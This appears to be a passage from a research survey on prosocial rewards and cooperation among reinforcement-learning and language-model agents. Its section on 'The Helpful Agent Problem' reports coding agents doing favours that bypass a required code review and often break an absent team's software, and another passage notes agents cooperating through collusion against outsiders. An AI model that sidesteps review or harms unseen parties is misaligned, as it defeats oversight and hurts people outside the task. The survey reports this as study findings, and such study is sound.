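Most groups had between two and seven members, and results can change quickly with size. In Cleanup, the total for inequity-averse agents fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, adding the others' rewards had raised the total to three times that of selfish agents. With nine agents, Mohamed and colleagues recorded an average of −2,268 for the same kind of reward, and all but one of the learners with a social term collapsed.

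## Simulations in which prosocial agents meet selfish or unfamiliar ones

Success among agents that trained together may not carry over to strangers. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, for example, uniformly altruistic agents took fixed roles as workers or eaters, which the paper describes as a failure to learn general behaviour. Cleanup needs both roles, because a group of only workers would leave its apples uneaten and a group of only eaters would soon have none.

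Agents trained on a fully shared reward also get no practice in dealing with exploiters, because each learns to raise the total reward rather than exploit the others. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, argues that nobody can therefore guarantee how they will behave towards uncooperative people or machines.

### Own payoff, partner's payoff and total

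As in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, a prosocial agent that meets a selfish one can raise the total while its own material payoff falls and its partner's rises. A paper may report only one of these three measures, and a game called Coins shows how far apart they can be. Two agents move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained some pairs on the sum of both rewards (α = 1) and others on their own rewards. The first kind learned to take only coins of their own colour, and the second kind took everything. Their published scores imply these average payoffs:

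| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two selfish agents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Prosocial agent, then selfish agent | −56 | 109 | 53 |
| Two prosocial agents | 68 | 68 | 136 |

Replacing one of two selfish agents with a prosocial one raises their combined score from 4 to 53 points. The prosocial agent's owner loses 58 points, and the selfish partner gains 107.

### The Melting Pot evaluations

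Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of games for testing how agents behave with strangers. Researchers can train agents in each game however they like. These "focal" agents are then tested in the same game with unfamiliar "background" agents, and the focal agents can't learn during the test. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. A third kind of test uses only copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work. To explain why they vary the mix, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

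The 2021 suite had 21 games and more than 80 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms for a billion steps in each game. They also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm on the group's average reward, except in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. The main score was the focal agents' own average payoff, on a scale where 0 usually corresponds to random actions and 1 to a selfish agent trained on the test itself.

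By this score, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones overall. In the Stag Hunt, and in a coordination game whose players prefer different outcomes, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random among strangers. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, and background agents that defected exploited them. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Selfish agents had no cleaning to exploit if nobody had learned to clean.

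The main score leaves out the background agents' payoffs. Leibo and colleagues measured these separately in tests with at least as many background agents as focal agents, and found that background agents earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were games about cooking and chemistry, in which the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' payoffs but made them slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some background agents found a prosocial agent to exploit and others didn't.

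Overall, then, prosocial agents earned less for themselves, while their partners usually earned more. This does not show that prosocial rewards lowered the total. The focal and background scores are on different scales, so they can't simply be added.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 tests and reached the same overall verdict. This time, though, prosocial agents did best in several games:

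- Clean Up, where again only prosocial agents clearly beat random play.
- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Stag Hunt, where strangers had exploited them in 2021.
- Two versions of Commons Harvest. In one, everyone has to spare the last apples in a patch, and in the other, two agents have to defend a patch together.

Agapiou and colleagues had changed the learning algorithms, their settings and some of the games, and they did not test which change reversed the Stag Hunt result. They also warn that they did not tune each method carefully and that some scores are misleading. In Coins, for instance, every method seemed to do well only because random play does so badly, and none had learned to cooperate. They conclude that to do well across the suite, agents would need to be able to shift between self-interest and prosociality as the situation requires.

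These results are now dated. The agents were small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, and Agapiou and colleagues present their scores only as a rough guide to what standard methods could do in 2022. Later work has often used the suite for other purposes. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained communicating agents on the summed reward in four of the games but left out the tests with strangers. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six games, including Clean Up and the Stag Hunt, to study how learners adapt to teammates whose behaviour is fixed. Neither aim requires comparing prosocial and selfish rewards, so progress on these games may not help much in choosing between them.

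### Mixed populations that learn together

Melting Pot's background agents don't change during a test. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied what happens when agents with different rewards all keep learning from one another. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section and gave agents nine types of reward. Five of them were:

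| Type | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Selfish | own payoff |
| Utilitarian | own payoff + partner's payoff (α = 1) |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the two payoffs / their sum) |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated in its last game |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating |

The other four types were antisocial opposites of the four moral types in the table. For example, the anti-utilitarian type tried to minimise the total, and the aggressive type got 5 for defecting. Of the moral types, only the utilitarian and equality types have prosocial reward terms in the sense used here, because the deontological and kindness rewards depend on what agents do, not on what anyone receives.

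Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the others. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's latest move, chose a partner and played one round. Tennant and colleagues ran each of the nine possible populations 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

Prosocial agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones, and deontological agents earned the least. The deontological reward penalised agents only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest partner was one that had just defected. Deontological agents learned to seek out anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which defected against them every time. They almost always cooperated with these partners, although their deontological reward would have been 0 whatever they did. Both antisocial types did especially well in the population with a deontological majority.

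The total payoff looks much better. Cooperation reached about 70% in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority and about 60% in the one with a deontological majority. With these payoffs, each act of cooperation adds 2 to a game's total, so the total for a pair was roughly 4.8 in the first two populations and 4.4 in the third, on a scale from 2 to 6. Because that gain is the same whether the partner cooperates in return or takes advantage, the payoff of the poorer player in each pair is more informative. It averaged about 1.5 in the utilitarian and kindness populations, but between 0.5 and 1 in the deontological one.

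Surrounding a selfish agent with prosocial ones did not usually make it cooperate. With a utilitarian majority, its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Its rate was highest with an equality majority, at close to 40%. A likely reason is that an equality agent gets its highest reward by matching its partner's move, so a selfish agent can't count on exploiting it. But mutual defection is also equal, and the equality agents never learned to cooperate fully. In the traffic theorems for mixed populations, the prosocial agents also bear the loss, which would matter more if low earners were replaced, as they are in evolutionary models.

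Partner selection can protect cooperators if agents prefer cooperators as partners. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier work in which it led even a purely selfish population to cooperate. Russell and Leung (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove that it promotes cooperation among self-interested learners under certain simple rules, but only if the agents' behaviour varies, because the choice of partner makes no difference when everyone behaves alike. Agents can also prefer defectors, as the deontological agents did because their reward made defectors the more attractive partners.

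### Agents that cooperate only with cooperators

A fixed prosocial weight takes no account of whether a partner cooperates in return. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore used prosocial reward to train only one part of an agent, which works as follows:

1. Before meeting its partner, the agent learns a cooperative way of playing from the summed reward and a selfish way from its own reward.
2. It starts by cooperating. If its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each of the two moves and estimates how much the partner gained.
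3. Once these gains add up to more than a set threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. Then it cooperates again.

A conditional cooperator plays a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, adapted to games in which cooperation takes many moves. In the game Coins, two conditional cooperators earned 63 points each, close to the 68 earned by each of two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, a conditional cooperator ended with −14 points, compared with −56 for an unconditional one. A conditional cooperator's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas an unconditional cooperator's partner earned 41 points more by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against each kind of partner, it learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate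 with the conditional one.

Estimating the partner's gain is essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected for the rest of the game after its partner's first unexpected move. It scored almost the same as a purely selfish agent, even when paired with itself, because it treated harmless differences in how agents cooperate as defection.

An agent often can't see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes an agent that decides whether to cooperate by watching only its own rewards. In the test game, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across and matures, and the other agent can catch it for 3 points. The paper's agent compares its earnings so far with a threshold between what it would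 expect with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one. It cooperates while its earnings are above the threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. It quickly stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting it and kept cooperating with cooperative ones.

An agent that judges its partner by its own rewards is slow to detect selfishness when harm is rare. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong in which an agent gains 1 point by scoring and its partner loses 2. They then made the loss less likely but proportionately larger. If the partner had, say, a 1 in 10 chance of losing 20 points, a selfish agent could score several times before its partner noticed anything wrong. When games with these rare losses were short, selfish agents exploited the agent that watched its own rewards, but not the one that estimated the expected effect of each move.

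Baker's agents learn when to cooperate without a built-in rule. In each training episode, Baker randomly decides which agents share rewards and how much weight each gives the others' rewards relative to its own. The agents see these weights with random noise added, and some get more noise than others. An agent that can't tell whether its partner shares its reward has to infer this from the partner's behavior. In the test, Baker removes all reward sharing, and each agent knows that it is playing for its own material payoff.

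In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents with ordinary selfish training always defected. When Baker instead trained agents on equally shared rewards that they could see perfectly, they never learned to reciprocate. In three-player games, agents also learned to treat a newcomer according to how it had treated others, though not reliably.

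| Design | What the agent must observe during play | What it needs in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating the partner's gain | the state of the game and the partner's moves | a simulator that includes the partner's rewards |
| Watching its own rewards | its own rewards | simulated earnings with cooperative and selfish partners |
| Random reward sharing | the partner's past moves, and its moves towards others if reputation is to matter | training with many different reward weights |

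Reciprocity can also benefit some agents at the expense of others. Baker tested three agents in a simulated world with enough food for two. Agents trained with random sharing earned more on average and died less often than selfish ones, but they did so by forming pairs that kept the third agent away from the food. In some settings, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which the average payoff alone would not show.

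### When prosocial agents disagree about what is best

The two designs with built-in rules assume that there is essentially one way to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games with several good outcomes that favour different agents. Suppose two companies' agents have to agree on one of two plans, and get nothing if they choose differently:

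| | Agent 2 chooses plan A | Agent 2 chooses plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 chooses plan A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses plan B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes by everyone's payoffs. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, so it ranks plan A first, with a total of 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian function uses only the worse-off agent's payoff, so it ranks plan B first, with 2 instead of 1. If agent 1 follows the utilitarian function and agent 2 the egalitarian one, they choose different plans and both get nothing, although neither is selfish. A larger prosocial weight α would not prevent this, because both plans are equilibria at any α from 0 to 1. If the agents chose the plan by a coin toss that both could see, they would get 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the best result under a third welfare function, the product of the two payoffs.

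Stastny and colleagues tested this with conditional cooperators like those of Lerer and Peysakhovich, training some on total reward and others on a welfare function that penalises inequality. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, agents trained separately still cooperated when they met. In a repeated version of the two-plan game and an asymmetric version of Coins, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they didn't. In asymmetric Coins, some agents also treated a partner's attempt at fairness as defection and punished it.

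A partial remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its own set before it considers punishment. In the two-plan game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets shared no welfare function.

But a flexible agent ends up following whichever welfare function an inflexible partner uses. The owner of agent 1 can therefore get 4 instead of 2 by deploying a strict utilitarian, and the owner of agent 2 can get 2 instead of 1 by deploying a strict egalitarian. Each owner can defend the choice as an impartial principle, but if both deploy these strict agents, the agents get nothing.

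## Experiments with language-model agents told to be prosocial

A designer can try to make a language model prosocial by instructing it to be. Unlike a reward term, which changes what an agent learns to maximise, an instruction changes the text the model reads. The instruction also sets no prosocial weight α, so a model told to be altruistic has to work out how much to give up and for whom.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, show how much this interpretation can vary. They asked three small models to write strategies for repeated games and then turn them into code. In half the prompts, they asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and in the other half for a "Selfish" one. In a four-player public goods game, the Collective strategies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated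 about 68% of the time, averaged over everything the other players might do, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's did so 39% of the time.

Experiments like this can show how particular models respond to a prosocial instruction and how groups of them fare, but not how agents would behave after training on a given α or which α a designer should choose.

### A migration game and its price of anarchy

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, gave no instruction to be altruistic. They placed 225 copies of one model in a simulated city with nine neighbourhoods of 50 places each. A resident's reward depends on the number of people in its neighbourhood, n:

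- n/25 if there are at most 25 residents
- 1.5 − n/50 if there are more

The reward peaks at 1 with 25 residents, and each missing neighbour lowers it twice as much as each extra one. Each round, agents choose whether to stay or move. The prompt describes both their own reward and the city's total, and the agents decide how to weigh the two.

Li and colleagues report a "price of anarchy" for each model, defined as the final total divided by the best possible total, so 1.0 is perfect and lower scores are worse. Unlike the usual price of anarchy, which measures the worst equilibrium, this score measures the outcome the agents reached.

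| Model | Score | Score with a public message board | Moves that raised the total without benefiting the mover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0% |
| Deepseek-V3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Deepseek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 54% |

(The last column is for cities without the board.) The paper calls the first three models "adaptive egoists" and the other three "altruistic optimizers".

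A perfect score is possible because the optimum is an equilibrium even for selfish agents. With 25 residents in every neighbourhood, everyone gets the maximum reward of 1 and nobody gains by moving. The game's bad outcomes are coordination failures, although the paper describes the game as a social dilemma.

Selfish agents reach those outcomes by emptying the smaller neighbourhoods. If an agent leaves a neighbourhood of 20 for one of 29, its reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while the 19 agents it leaves lose 0.04 each and the 29 it joins lose 0.02 each. The smaller neighbourhood is then less attractive, so more agents leave. If two neighbourhoods empty completely and the rest hold 32 or 33 agents each, no agent gains by moving, because the first to enter an empty neighbourhood would get only 0.04. The total reward is then 0.857 of the optimum, almost exactly the share that o1-mini and o3-mini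 reached.

A little concern for others would prevent this. The agent in the example would stay put at any α above 0.075, because the others would lose 1.34 in total if it moved. But once two neighbourhoods are empty, even full concern isn't enough to refill them. An agent that left a neighbourhood of 33 for an empty one would lose 0.80, and its 32 former neighbours would gain only 0.64 in total. The altruistic models therefore succeeded by acting before two neighbourhoods had emptied.

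Their perfect scores are also compatible with very small prosocial weights. In one published log, a Deepseek-R1 agent gives up 0.02 to gain 1.42 for the others, which is worthwhile at any α above 0.014. In another, an o1-mini agent takes an extra 0.02 and leaves the others 1.46 worse off, which an α just above 0.014 would have prevented. We can't tell from these choices whether the Deepseek-R1 agent cares about others as much as itself or only slightly.

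The two types are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Without the message board, Qwen2.5-7B made no moves that benefited itself at the city's expense, but a third of its moves lowered both its own reward and the total, which looks more like error than egoism. Li and colleagues say the message board made o1-mini more altruistic, but the model did just as well without the board (0.936) when prompted to think about how its moves would affect other people's decisions. Li and colleagues also describe the models' tendencies as intrinsic, although every prompt mentioned the collective reward. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for later models.

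### When restraint helps nobody

An instruction to be prosocial may lead an agent to take less even when nobody benefits. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups that fish in a shared lake. Agents choose how hard to fish, can pay to punish one another, hear how some of the others have done, and vote on a common rule. They never see a formula for their payoffs. Each starts with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" (altruistic) or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" (selfish). Agents must eat a fixed amount each round, and a run ends when an agent starves, the fish run out or 50 rounds pass.

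In a harsh environment, where fish reproduced slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whether they were altruistic or selfish. In a rich environment, selfish groups of the smaller models often lasted longer, because some altruistic groups caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its fishing and often reached the 50-round limit, especially when it started with selfish norms. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious rules and typically lasted about 30 rounds.

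One norm can't suit both lakes because their fish stocks grow at different rates. Without running the stock down, a group can take at most 5% of the lake's capacity each round in the harsh setting and 15% in the rich one. A group that fished the rich lake as cautiously as the harsh one would catch only a third of what it sustainably could. An agent can't tell from the norm "preserve the lake" how many fish it can take. A true prosocial weight counts everyone's welfare, so it would not favour starvation, but the agent would still need to learn how fast the fish reproduce.

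The starting norm also mattered much less than the model. In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix of norms for 2%. In the harsh environment, the mix had no significant effect when all models were pooled, though its effect differed between models. Each combination had only ten runs.

The strategies that Willis and colleagues collected show the same excess in a game with a threshold. Each player keeps 1 point by not contributing, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. In a group of four, the players' total is 10 points when exactly two contribute but only 8 when all four do. Groups of only Collective strategies contributed too much, and welfare was highest when about half the strategies were Collective. No positive α would make it worthwhile to contribute beyond the threshold, since the contributor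 gives up a point and helps nobody. But the players couldn't communicate and saw only how many had contributed in the previous round, so they had no easy way to agree on who should stop.

### When users copy the highest earners

Even a well-judged prosocial instruction works only while people keep using it. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

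| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total and 100% at the highest. In the threshold game with groups of 64, the 23% is about what the players would get if nobody ever contributed.

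Part of the difference between group sizes comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution of 1 and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that a small group sometimes consists entirely of Collective assistants. Such a group can earn enough for other users to copy it, whereas a group of 64 nearly always includes some selfish assistants that take advantage of the rest.

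The simulation assumes that users can see what others earn and switch freely, so it is better evidence of the direction of competitive pressure than of how fast real users would respond. The results depended on how strongly users favoured high earners, but larger groups were still at greater risk at the other strengths tested.

### Mechanisms that work for selfish agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such pressure as a reason to change the game instead of the agents. They told agents to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas with two or three players, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

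The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so they can reward or punish past behaviour.
- With reputation, partners change every round but can see one another's record.
- With mediation, a player may let a third party choose its action. The mediator's plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
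- With contracts, players can agree on payments between them that depend on their actions.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Under a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator pay it 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. A prosocial weight above 1/2 would also make cooperation the better choice, but a prosocial agent that met a defector would still get 0. With the contract it would get 2, a difference that matters to a company that deploys one agent among competitors' agents.

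The percentages below are scaled so that universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%. The last column uses replicator dynamics to increase the share of models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | After selection for higher earners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
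| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for higher earners drove out cooperation in the unmodified games but strengthened it under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is the main argument for mechanisms over prosocial instructions, which depend on every user or developer choosing to include them. But Tewolde and colleagues did not test prosocial agents, so their results do not directly compare the two. They also used groups of only two or three. The games of Willis and colleagues already lasted 20 rounds, and repetition did not preserve cooperation in anonymous groups of 64. None of these experiments shows that contracts or mediators would.

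Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can make the cooperative outcome an equilibrium, though reputation requires the fuller record for their strongest result, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. A mechanism can therefore turn an incentive conflict into a coordination problem that the players still have to solve. Contracts also need someone to enforce them and something to pay with, and they don't guarantee a fair division. Under contracts, before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff for universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%.

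### Whose welfare counts

Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can also cooperate at the expense of others, as companies do when they collude. Neither a contract nor a prosocial instruction specifies which people or agents count as the group. In the theorems of Han and colleagues, agents loyal only to their own group had worse guarantees than selfish ones. Language models can behave similarly without being told to help.

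Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two coding agents to work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent earns points only for its own task. One needs a change to a file the other owns, and such changes are supposed to go through a reviewer. In ten of every twelve tasks, the reviewer is unavailable. The owner can make the change itself, which respects its file permissions but bypasses the review. The researchers call this a favour. It earns the owner nothing, and the other agent can't return it because the two never swap roles.

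Half of these ten tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks the software of a team that isn't present. A safe alternative always exists. The study, published in October 2026, tested four recent models:

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that harmed an absent team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 67–70% | 25–50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42–60% | 52–70% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 34–43% | 43–75% |
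| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover two kinds of warm-up. For the first three models, harm was less common when the agents had previously seen the reviewer reject harmful changes. Overall, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks did harm. In a second test, based on real open-source projects and with no absent teams, every model did at least one favour in 95% of runs.

The agents acted as if they gave some weight to their partner's success. The harm to the absent teams does not prove that the agents gave those teams no weight, because the tests they could run still passed after a harmful change, so the agents often had no direct sign of the damage.

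Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-6-Luna. The first three rows below use a mixture of traps and harmless tasks, and the others use only traps.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | Tasks the requester completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra rule | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Make only changes that your own task needs | 0% | none | 0% |
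| No extra rule, traps only | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm to absent teams | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Report of which files caused harm | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83% |
| Report of the exact change that caused harm | 87% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

The rule about whom to ask stopped direct requests to the owner, but owners still saw requests to the reviewer in a shared channel and acted on them without being asked. The rule limiting agents to their own tasks ended all favours, including harmless ones, so no requester could finish while the reviewer was away.

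The harm penalty is the closest thing in these five studies to a prosocial reward term. Each agent gains 10 points for each of its own tests that passes and loses 10 for each of the absent teams' tests that fails. The scoring therefore weighs outsiders' losses as heavily as the agent's own gains, but gives no weight to the partner's success, so an agent that only maximised its score would have no reason to do favours and some reason to avoid them. GPT-6-Luna still did favours in 70.5% of tasks, which suggests that a scoring rule in a prompt competes with a model's existing habit of helping.

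Information seems to have mattered at least as much as the penalty. Agents that received reports on earlier harm but no penalty reduced the harm rate about as much as penalized agents did, and completed more tasks. Penalized agents also learned when they had lost points, so part of the penalty's effect may have come from that information. A designer who adds absent parties to an agent's reward also has to give the agent a way to learn how its actions affect them.

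In a smaller comparison, again with GPT-6-Luna, requesters did not need favours when the reviewer was available throughout. Favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and the share of tasks that requesters completed rose from 54% to 93%. The reviewer approved only changes that did not harm the absent teams.

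## Experiments with language models trained on moral or collective rewards

Training a language model on a prosocial reward changes the model itself, so the effects could last regardless of the prompt, whereas a prosocial instruction affects the model only while it is in the prompt. But a model that earns a high reward in a few training games may have learned to give weight to others' payoffs, or it may have learned only which answers those games reward. To find out which, researchers have to test the model in situations that training did not cover.

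### Moral rewards in a single game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied rewards like those in their earlier study of mixed populations to Gemma2-2b, a small open model. It played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section, and they trained it by reinforcement learning on four rewards:

| Reward | What the model received each round |
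| --- | --- |
| Selfish | its own points |
| Utilitarian | both players' points added together (α = 1) |
| Deontological | a penalty if it defected after its partner had cooperated |
| Selfish and deontological | its own points, minus the same penalty |

Of these four, only the utilitarian reward contains a prosocial term.

The prompt showed the payoffs and both players' last moves but never named the game, and it called the actions "action1" and "action2". This made it harder for the model to draw on descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in its pretraining data. The model played with either a tit-for-tat program or another language model that was also learning. The models learned strategies that fitted their moral rewards. A model first trained on the selfish reward could also unlearn its selfish strategy when the researchers switched it to a moral reward.

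Success in this game is weak evidence of what the utilitarian model learned. Cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the partner does, the payoffs stayed the same, and "action1" always meant cooperation. (The researchers swapped the labels only in a separate run.) A model could therefore earn the highest utilitarian reward by always answering "action1", without reading the payoffs.

Tests in other games are more informative. Tennant and colleagues report that certain moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, though these also have two players and a table of payoffs and so closely resemble the training game. The researchers also acknowledge that a designer must specify the reward for each training environment, which is much harder for open-ended work than for a two-by-two table.

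*MoralReason* (2025) tests whether moral training carries over to new situations, using written dilemmas instead of games. It rewards a model for decisions that match a chosen moral framework, then scores it on dilemmas that differ from the training set. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 with utilitarian training and from 0.21 to 0.66 with deontological training, while training on virtue ethics worked less well. A trained moral preference can evidently carry over to new dilemmas. But nobody in a written dilemma responds to the model's choice, so these scores don't measure how the model would treat a partner that exploits it.

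### Training on worked examples

Researchers can also train a model on the choices that a given reward implies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Before training, the model cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 30% for human subjects, and it hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Prompts describing it as selfish or moral changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond sensibly to payoffs.

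Lu and colleagues then trained two versions on 400 worked examples each. One version maximised its own expected payoff. The other had a "universalising" preference, which gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

reward = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects the other to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other used the same strategy)

They set κ to 0.5. This formula does not include the other player's payoff, so it is not a prosocial reward term. They did not train an altruistic version, and most of their examples were games in which an altruist would have chosen differently.

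The difference matters most after the other player has defected. In all six test Prisoner's Dilemmas, an agent with α = 1 would still cooperate, because cooperating gives a total of at least 100 points and defecting gives at most 60. The universalising model had instead learned a form of conditional cooperation. It cooperated in 89% of cases where the other player had cooperated first, but in only 6% of cases where the other player had defected.

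The training carried over unevenly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish model never cooperated with a player who had just cooperated. In a trust game, a player who has received an investment faces a similar choice between returning part of the money and keeping everything. Keeping everything always paid more, yet the selfish model returned money 55% of the time. This was well below the untrained model's 95%, but far above the 0% that its training objective implied.

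In a price-setting test, two models acted as competing sellers, and the prompt encouraged either collusion or competition. Untrained GPT-4o set the highest prices under both prompts, and came close to monopoly prices when the prompt encouraged collusion. Under the competitive prompt, the selfish model charged the price theory predicts for selfish sellers, and the universalising model charged significantly less.

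Lu and colleagues interpret the low prices as a sign that moral preferences make agents more competitive, but their formula predicts higher prices. Both sellers earn more if both charge slightly more than the selfish equilibrium price, so a seller that considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does should raise its price. The model may have learned something broader than the formula, such as a general tendency to be fair, including to customers. That would benefit customers, but a designer couldn't then predict the model's behaviour in a new setting from the preference used to train it.

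### A few trained agents among untrained ones

When many companies deploy agents in the same environment, no designer can train all of them. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore trained "seed" agents to persuade others to cooperate. Two teams of five play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each round, each team's members argue in turn and then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

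The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to imitate persuasive arguments for cooperation written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, instead of training it with a reward. In scenarios not included in the training, a team of five ordinary Qwen3 agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 62.2% when one of the trained agents, called seeds, replaced an ordinary agent, and to 95.6% with more seeds. When a single seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell to 38%, so most of its influence came from its arguments. The seeds also influenced agents built on other companies' models.

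A suitable prompt can have as much influence as training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had more influence than the trained seed when given cooperative instructions, but less without them.

Hsing and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents gather two kinds of food and have to trade to survive. They prompted every agent to exploit others. In a population of trained agents, 91.5% of interactions ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% among untrained agents, and 85% of agents died of old age instead of starvation, compared with 13%. This is the best evidence in these studies that trained cooperation can carry over to a quite different setting, even against instructions. Because all 100 agents in that population had the training, the result doesn't show that cooperation spreads from trained agents to untrained ones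 in Sugarscape.

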